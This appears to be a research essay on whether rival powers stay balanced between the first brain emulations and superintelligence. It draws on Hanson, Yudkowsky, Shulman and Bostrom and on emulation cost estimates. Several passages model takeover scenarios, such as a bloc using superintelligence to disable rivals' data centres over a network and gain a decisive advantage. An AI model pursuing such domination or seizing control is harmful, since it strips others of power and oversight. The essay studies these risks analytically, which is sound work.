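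In 2008 he was less categorical. He expected some groups to try larger reorganisations of emulated minds, and thought that such a wealthy society "may well be up to the task", though the easy gains would come first. A long gap therefore requires engineers to take a long time to get from simplifying neurons to understanding circuits, despite constant pressure to cut costs, but it could happen even if emulations became cheap.

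### Two years that last two thousand

In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the era might last only a year or two but would seem to its inhabitants to last for millennia. His typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed, so two calendar years hold twenty successive careers of a century each. When Hanson says the era is long enough to be worth studying, he means that cultures and institutions have plenty of time to change.

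Hanson bases his estimate of a year or two on earlier eras, in each of which the economy doubled seven to ten times. After another ten doublings at the new rate, the economy might be ready for a further change. He calls such forecasts "clearly fantastic" and admits that they rest on a few data points and on patterns nobody understands well. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that something else may happen after a year or two, "I know not what".

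*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that this kind of extrapolation from past eras needs a rule for when it applies. A nuclear explosion that wrecked the world economy would do so in minutes, which would break every historical trend, but nobody would use those trends to decide whether a bomb could do it. The objection seems right for the end of the emulation era, because the number of times the farming economy doubled is no evidence of how hard it is to build a superintelligence.

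Hanson's argument in *Researcher returns diminish* is better because it starts from AI itself. He estimated that at past rates a typical branch of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level. Three centuries is twenty doublings of an economy that doubles every 15 years. If AI is halfway there when emulations arrive, the remaining ten doublings take ten months in an economy that doubles monthly. The time falls to five months if being able to inspect emulated brains doubles the pace of AI relative to other fields. It rises to twenty months if half of all growth comes from making more emulations, because each doubling then brings only half as much innovation. For emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, five to twenty months is roughly 400 to 1,700 subjective years.

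The weakest assumption in this calculation is that AI starts at the halfway point. One reader commented under the post that it had aged badly, and AI has improved much faster than Hanson expected. His method still works with a different starting point. If AI had covered nine tenths of the distance when the first emulation arrived, two doublings would remain, and the gap would last about two months. Since he was estimating the time to human-level AI, superintelligence would take somewhat longer unless it followed immediately.

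The era would seem short to some emulations. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest emulations is a ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation who retired to that speed would experience two calendar years as about six thousandths of a second. She would retire under one political order and immediately find herself in the next, with no say in what happened in between.

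A short calendar gap isn't necessarily safe either. According to a list of objections at Econlib, a small risk of conflict between emulations and humans in each emulation generation adds up to a very high risk in each human generation. If the risk is 1% per subjective generation of 25 years, the total risk over the 80 generations in a two-year era is 55%.

### When the gap ends, and who is ahead

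Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. An audience member asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the present world. Hanson said he had no doubt it could. Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked whether an object that size could do it too, and Hanson said it probably could.

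The two men agreed that such capability was possible, but Yudkowsky complained that Hanson moved back and forth between whether the potential exists and whether it is centralised. The same distinction applies to the end of the gap. Hanson's ten doublings are an estimate only of when the gap ends, which depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. Whether a balance survives depends on how far apart the powers are when they build it, and on what the first to build it can do before the others catch up. Five powers could reach superintelligence on the same day after a gap of two months, or one could reach it alone after a century.

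### Two blocs a month apart

Suppose bloc A gets its first emulations one calendar month before bloc B, and both run their best researchers at a thousand times human speed. A's researchers are then about 83 subjective years ahead, which is longer than the time between the first transistor and 2026.

Progress might be gradual. For example, superintelligence might take a thousand small improvements, each raising a bloc's capability by 1%, and each bloc might find a hundred of them a month. If nothing leaks, B is a hundred improvements behind when A finishes, and A is 2.7 times as capable. If B can copy each improvement a week after A finds it, B is only 23 behind, and A is 26% more capable. B then reaches superintelligence a week after A. The fastest researchers still experience that week as 19 years, but A faces a nearly equal opponent throughout it.

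Now suppose that everything depends on one idea and that partial progress is useless. Each bloc has a constant chance of finding it, with an average wait of ten months. A's head start now hardly affects who wins, since A finds the idea first only about 55% of the time. But the winner's advantage is much larger than before. The loser needs about ten more months on average, or more than 800 subjective years, and finds the idea within a week of the winner in only about one case in fifty. Two blocs that were almost equal throughout the gap can therefore be very unequal when it ends.

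With more competitors, the first two discoveries would come closer together. If ten equal blocs searched independently, the second discovery would follow the first after about five weeks on average, compared with ten months for two blocs. But the wait for the first discovery would also be shorter, at one month on average instead of five.

B might also steal the idea or the finished program, but it would have to do so before A used superintelligence to control its rivals. If A has to build new factories and weapons first, that takes calendar time, and B may get a copy before they are ready. But if A can shut down B's data centres over a network on the first day, a theft the following week would be too late.

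### Bostrom's second transition

In the chapter on multipolar scenarios in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a world that was divided after the first machine minds arrived might unify later. He describes treaties and superorganisms as possible routes, along with a "second transition", in which another technological jump gives one power a decisive advantage. In his main example, the first machine minds are emulations, and the jump comes when they build an AI that can improve itself.

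Bostrom imagines two projects that go through the first transition a few days apart, slowly enough that the leader never gains a decisive advantage. Research then speeds up by a factor of thousands or millions. If the next breakthrough takes only days or hours to develop, the same lead of a few days can now be decisive. He also recognizes that this effect disappears if espionage and other leaks speed up as much as research does. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the second transition is compared with everything else happening at the time.

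How much time a government has to respond depends on how fast its officials think. If A takes a week to get from the breakthrough to dominance, officials in B who run at a thousand times human speed have 19 subjective years to notice, spy, negotiate or retaliate, while a biological president has seven days. So a balance between governments run by fast emulations could survive a jump that would overwhelm governments run by people, provided the responses did not depend on slow physical work such as building weapons.

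Bostrom also thought that a power with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it the second time. Its leaders would have better advice about what the advantage meant, and digital minds with backups would have less to fear from retaliation, as in Shulman's first-strike example. In a later chapter, he pointed out that if emulations come first, the world has to survive the arrival of both emulations and AI. Whether that is worse than facing AI alone depends on how much the experience of emulation reduces the danger from AI.

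If the powers could see the second transition coming, they might agree to go through it together, but Hanson would not rely on such an agreement. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that global coordination is very hard and that competition will therefore continue for a long time.

### Better designs or more knowledge

The 2011 debate was mainly about whether the last step is more like a thousand small improvements or one idea. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured the motion by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, though the moderator called the count highly unscientific.

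Hanson argued that a mind is powerful mostly because of its content, the vast number of things it knows and can do. He compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because of thousands of details rather than its layout. If somebody built a better-planned city in the desert, few New Yorkers would move there. Yudkowsky thought that architecture, the basic design of the mind, mattered more. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans but don't do science, and humans overtook species that had been accumulating skills for much longer. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build an AI, and certainly not a thousand.

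Emulations remove one of Hanson's objections. He doubted that a machine in a basement could catch up with the world, because it would start out knowing almost nothing. The emulated staff of a large bloc would already know whatever the people they were copied from knew, and could teach it to whatever they built. His other main argument still applies. In a blog post after the debate, he wrote that the general advantages of silicon don't count in favour of a takeover, since every competing team has them. Both blocs in the example can copy their researchers and speed them up, so to get far ahead, one of them needs a powerful insight that the other lacks.

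In the debate Hanson volunteered that emulation fitted Yudkowsky's fears better than other kinds of AI, because an emulation that is almost right is useless, while one that is right works as well as a person. He compared this to a signal from aliens, which is noise until somebody decodes it, and then delivers all their technology at once. He saw no such threshold for other AI, which he expected to gain human abilities a few at a time. He could therefore expect a gradual second transition even if the first was sudden. This is plausible for ordinary AI, because a system with only half of a person's abilities can still do useful work. It is less clear for a system that improves its own design, where a small gain in ability might make the next one possible.

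*The Age of Em* states the case against a takeover most concisely, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson lists fifteen reasons, including that the high-level design of AI systems has made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, that new designs are increasingly rare, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader commented that the works Hanson cites often support him less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

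The passage is about one small team with a tiny share of the world's resources. A team with a millionth of the world's capability would have to improve about a millionfold, relative to everyone else, to match the rest of the world combined. A bloc with a third of the world's capability would only have to double. Hanson's arguments make a millionfold jump look very unlikely, but they give little ground for doubting a twofold one. They are therefore a much better reason to expect a balance to survive among many small powers than among three large ones.

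His historical argument, that each transition has spread its gains more widely than the last, is also weaker now. In the *Introduction* he accepts that emulations would break this trend, since the descendants of a tiny fraction of humanity would dominate the new world. If emulations would break the trend, it is poor evidence about the later transition to superintelligence.

An exchange near the end of the debate supports Hanson on a smaller point. Yudkowsky mentioned Shulman's argument that whoever had emulations 10% faster than anyone else's would soon control the whole market. He cited a study that found some factories were five times as productive as others and the worst took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that the faster emulations would not take over in practice, though only because real markets are inefficient. Markets run by emulations might correct differences in productivity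 much faster.

### Chain reactions

Two years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a question about returns on investment by asking how much further improvement a mind gets when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He compared this to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases others, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

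Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on the delay between generations as well as on the size of k.

Yudkowsky describes three positions on the k of intelligence. In the "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, so millions of von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one. Shulman's million copies would then fail, and the gap between the first emulations and a singularity might never end. In the "combustion", k is just above 1, as in today's economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of total progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson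 had not confirmed it. Under combustion, two blocs a month apart would probably stay close, at least if they kept sharing.

In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short. An AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky's main argument for this case is that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a larger or faster brain, which humans have never been able to do. Emulations would already have part of this advantage, since their owners could spend any profit on running them faster. An AI would therefore have a smaller advantage over emulations than over biological humans, though it could still gain a great deal if it could redesign its mind and they could not.

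The delay between generations matters as much for the two blocs as it did for Fermi. Suppose that each round of self-improvement makes an AI 1% better. If a round takes a week, because the AI has to be retrained and tested on a large part of the bloc's hardware, a month's lead makes A's AI about 4% better than B's. If a round takes an hour, the same lead makes it more than a thousand times as capable. Powers that wanted to stay in balance would have good reason to agree on slow rounds with long tests between them, and inspectors could at least measure how long a round took.

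A longer gap can make the final step to superintelligence smaller or larger. If progress is gradual, emulations have more time to make the easy improvements, leaving fewer for an AI to make suddenly. But if superintelligence depends on one idea, hardware keeps accumulating until somebody has that idea. After ten monthly doublings, whoever has it could run their new AI on about a thousand times as many computers as they had at the start of the gap.

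## Whether emulations will come before superintelligence

All six premises concern a period that starts with the first working emulation and ends with superintelligence. Hanson could assume that order in 2008 because he had set aside other kinds of machine intelligence. If superintelligence comes first, the period never happens. Which comes first depends on how soon anyone could emulate a human brain and how soon AI will surpass people without copying a brain.

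### Worms, flies and a speck of human cortex

Maps of the brain's wiring are further advanced than the other data that an emulation needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) counts about ten wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons. Researchers have also mapped entire brains of adult fruit flies, with about 140,000 neurons each. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest mapped piece of human brain is the same size, which is less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

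Recordings of living neurons lag well behind. Nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling single cells apart. The closest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. They lasted minutes or hours and were usually too slow to catch individual signals. In mice the record is about 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect full recordings of a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to work out how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

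The best worm simulation, BAAIWorm, appeared in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. A real worm learns which smells mean food, but BAAIWorm can't learn because its synapse strengths never change.

The best-known fly model, built at Berkeley in the same year, uses the complete wiring diagram. When researchers fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, the resulting network activity matched recordings from feeding flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and Schons points out that the model does not fly, learn, socialise or sing.

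One worm experiment shows why a wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain. Researchers activated neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom may be right that a team could emulate a brain from low-level facts without understanding thought, but the team would need many more facts than a wiring diagram supplies.

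### A date with fifty-year error bars

Schons thinks that researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish in the next three to eight years, for around $100 million. If they succeed, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human. That puts the first human emulation between the late 2040s and nearly the end of the century, a range that includes Sandberg's 2014 median of 2064.

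Progress in brain mapping has made these dates less far-fetched. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost at least $7 billion, almost all of it for human proofreaders, and could take 17 years. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million, thanks to better tracing software and a polymer that swells brain tissue until its synapses are visible under ordinary microscopes. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

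Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers would probably have to combine data from many brains. Such a program would not count as an emulation in the sense used in this debate, since Hanson's and Shulman's arguments both start from a skilled worker who keeps her training when copied. A generic brain would have to learn a worker's skills after it was switched on, which a model with fixed synapses could not do.

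The memo mentioned earlier, which argues that emulation is unlikely to mature before superintelligent AI, identifies learning as the biggest uncertainty. Researchers have well-established equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but not for how synapses change over hours and days. This is partly because imaging a synapse in enough detail to see its structure destroys the tissue, so nobody can observe the same synapse twice that way. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all alter these slow changes. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for them might therefore think clearly at first and then gradually go wrong, as a person might after months on an unfamiliar drug. An employer could reset it every day, as Shulman proposed for other reasons, but that would prevent it from learning a job over time.

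### How long AI would need to build one

The memo's author expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. This is one person's guess, but it does not seem unusual. The explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that researchers tend to expect the first AGI to come by a route other than emulation. For emulation to come first, even on Schons's optimistic date, AI would have to stay short of superintelligence for more than twenty years.

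AI could bring emulation forward, but probably not by enough to change which comes first. Schons doubts that AI's help will add up across dozens of interdependent steps, because chemistry and tissue handling largely determine the pace. If physical work accounts for half of a twenty-year programme, even an infinitely fast AI scientist would save only ten years.

The memo estimates how long brain emulation would take if AGI already existed and funding were unlimited. Researchers would first have to learn the rules by which neurons change, which would take three to twelve months because each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature. They would then scan and test at least one mouse brain (two to four months) before scanning a human one (another two to four). These ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's overall estimate is about six months if everything works the first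 time and, more realistically, over a year.

The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would require about 16,000 specialised microscopes, while the world now makes a few hundred of comparable types a year. A three-month scan would require four times as many. The author made these calculations with an AI system's help and describes them as rough, so they are more useful for showing which steps take time than for predicting exact dates.

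Even if AGI comes first, researchers could still build emulations before superintelligence if AI systems took several years to go much beyond human level, or if governments banned them from doing so. There would then be a gap between the first emulations and a singularity. The memo considers a long ban the only situation in which emulations could matter much for the transition to AI. It multiplies two guesses of 10% to get a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree on such a ban.

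### Twenty thousand chips for one mind

By the memo's estimates, the first human emulations would be far more expensive than the ones Hanson and Shulman imagined. Each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, mostly to hold the state of about 170 trillion synapses in memory. At $2 an hour per chip, one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

It would also be slow. The program divides each second of brain time into 10,000 steps, and every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for one step take about 11 millionths of a second. At five times human speed, a step can last at most 20 millionths of a second, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 millionths, which is too short even for the calculations. At Hanson's typical speed of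 a thousand times human, it is a tenth of a millionth, in which light travels about 30 metres. Signals between distant parts of a brain take milliseconds to arrive, so a better program might relax these limits somewhat by not synchronising everything at every step, but a thousandfold speed-up would still need very different hardware.

| | Assumed by Hanson or Shulman | The memo's central estimate |
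|---|---|---|
| Cost of an hour's work | Less than a human wage | 40 to 200 times the wage of a senior professional |
| Speed | About 1,000 times human | At most about 5 times human |
| Number of copies | Up to millions, or more | About 20, on 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 |
| Subjective length of a two-year gap | 2,000 years | 10 years |

A million copies at human speed would need 20 billion chips, about 500 times the world's expected stock at the end of 2026. But the comparison is a little unfair to Hanson, who expected the first emulations to be inefficient and engineers to cut their cost by several orders of magnitude. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's mental work is about a thousandth of what this kind of detailed simulation uses. If engineers could cut both computing and memory by that factor, the cost would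 fall from $40,000 an hour to $40, and Hanson's economy would be possible again. The memo suggests one method, training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, but says it is doubtful that the imitation would stay faithful over months or years.

The prices are also from 2026. If emulation arrived in 2048 and the price of computing had halved every two years until then, the same hardware would cost about $20 an hour. So a single scenario should not combine the memo's expensive emulations with Schons's late date. Emulations would be expensive if AI helped to build them soon, but could be cheap from the start if they took until mid-century.

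### What slow and expensive emulations would change

If emulations do come first, at something like the memo's cost and speed, Shulman's argument that a leader would pull away becomes much weaker. Twenty emulations running at five times human speed do the work of about a hundred people, which would add little to a project that already employs thousands. The second premise, that a lead does not compound, would therefore be fairly safe for some years. The third premise, about copies acting together, would matter little while there were so few copies. The fifth would be easier to satisfy, since a balance of power has much less time to break down in ten subjective years than in two thousand.

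The first premise becomes harder to judge. A slow, expensive emulation gives rivals warning, as Miller expected, and they have a long time to catch up before anybody profits. But Hanson's close race depended on dozens of competitors, and few organisations could spend tens of billions of dollars on a product that cost 40 times as much as a human employee. The race might be between three or four governments. They would have nothing worth selling, so they would also have less contact with customers and suppliers, through whom methods usually leak.

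The sixth premise is weakened most. In the discussion of Bostrom's second transition, governments run by fast emulations had 19 subjective years to respond to a rival's week of dominance. At five times human speed, they would have 35 days. They might manage to hold an emergency meeting and protest, but they could hardly develop a new defence.

Slow emulations would not end the gap through their own research either. Shulman's million copies could not exist, so the date of superintelligence would depend on ordinary AI research by people and AI systems. Any project that wanted more researchers would run AI systems rather than emulations, because by the memo's calculation the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

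### Copying part of a brain

Work on emulation might help AI to arrive first. Opponents of such research argue that some of the brain's parts and processes are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will understand some of them years before the rest. If researchers discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, they still could not emulate anyone, because they would lack the wiring, the hormones and the slow changes in synapses. But an AI company could build the learning rule into its next model straight away.

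The opponents add that emulation projects would fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. A team that did not know how a circuit worked could train an artificial network to do the same job. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then gradually diverge, as the artificial parts learned in their own way. It would be a new kind of AI, partly copied from a brain, with no guarantee of human values.

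In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that an almost-right emulation is useless. That is probably true of a whole mind, since nobody would employ an emulated lawyer who was insane. But parts of the emulation could still be useful, just as a rival could learn from the engine of a crashed aircraft.

A better objection comes from the history of AI. The memo lists the main advances since the 1950s and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two: the idea of a neural network, in 1958, and the convolutional networks of 1989, which were long the standard design for recognising images. Its guess is that neuroscience most likely contributes nothing to AI progress now, with an expected contribution of about 3%. On these figures, spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day.

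If AI gets stuck, the historical record may understate the danger that brain research will speed it up. Emulations have a good chance of coming first only if AI stalls for decades, and in that case an idea from the brain might be what AI researchers were missing. For this case, the memo allows a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds AI up by five years, which is an expected speedup of one year per decade and no longer negligible.

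Some researchers who share the opponents' worry would make an exception for brain mapping. A connectome records which neurons connect to which, but not how the connections change with experience, so an AI company might learn little from it. This exception is sensible as long as the mappers do not also work out the learning rules, which they must eventually do to build a working emulation.

A government could try to keep the whole project secret until it had a complete emulation, but the project would need many specialists for many years and would lose much of the help that science normally gets from open publication. Leaks also create a problem for the argument from a long gap, which relies on them to keep the emulation projects close together. If methods leak easily between those projects, partial results will leak to AI companies too, making a long gap less likely.

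### If AI comes first

If superintelligence comes first, there is no interval between the first emulations and a singularity, and the distribution of power is largely decided before anyone has been emulated. The arguments about compounding leads, secrecy and first strikes still apply, since most of them don't depend on the minds being human. A company with human-level AI can copy its researchers and speed them up much as Shulman's project could. Only the argument about loyalty changes completely, because an AI has no childhood or country, and its makers would have to rely on training instead of choosing a trustworthy person to scan.

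If one state already controlled a superintelligence and could overrule every other state, it would decide whether anyone built scanning plants, who could enter them and how much computing each emulation got. Even a foreign president would need its permission to be emulated. Emulations would add nothing to this state's power, however many it ran.

If several powers have superintelligence, each can emulate whomever it likes. The copies would do little of the work, because AI would do it better and more cheaply, but they might still matter as citizens. If a state gave every copy a vote, a clan could gain a majority by multiplying, as described earlier. States might also disagree about whether a copy inherits the original's property, or whether one country may run a copy of another's citizen without consent. These disputes could be bitter, but states with AI would fight them with weapons that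 did not depend on emulation.

If superintelligence came first, emulations would arrive too late to guide the transition. The people who controlled the first AI systems might later emulate trusted advisers, but they would choose the advisers. Since the scanning methods now foreseen destroy the brain, a volunteer would also have to die before finding out whether those people meant to run her copy honestly, or at all.

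### Leaks in today's AI industry

Today's AI industry is a limited analogy for the leakage that the first premise requires, because its products are not emulations. Leading AI models are expensive to develop and commercially valuable, so their developers have good reason to keep their methods secret. If rivals still stay close behind the leader, either those methods are spreading or other teams are finding them independently.

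Either would give the first premise some support. Even frequent changes of leader would not be conclusive, though, because they show how long a leader stays in front, not how far ahead it is.

Some of what helps AI developers keep up with one another might not help emulation developers. AI developers sell access to their models, so a rival can study the answers from a leader's model and train its own model partly on them. An emulation's answers would reveal much less about how to make another. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate her style but would make up any childhood memory she hadn't written down, because the diary contains far too little information to specify her brain. A rival would have to steal the emulation or repeat the scan.

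Even in AI, a close race now might not stay close once AI does most AI research. If the leader's best researchers were programs, it would lose fewer secrets through staff changing jobs, as would an emulation project. It could also keep its newest model for its own research and sell an older one, so public rankings would still show a close race after it had pulled ahead. And if the return on research is high enough for progress to accelerate, a lead that stays the same in months becomes a growing lead in capability.

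If AI research sped up, a constant lag would not keep rivals equally close. Suppose a follower is four months behind and research becomes five times as fast. The lag would then equal twenty months of research at today's pace. To stay as close as before, the follower would have to copy the leader within about 24 days. Software might spread that quickly, but new data centres would take longer to build.
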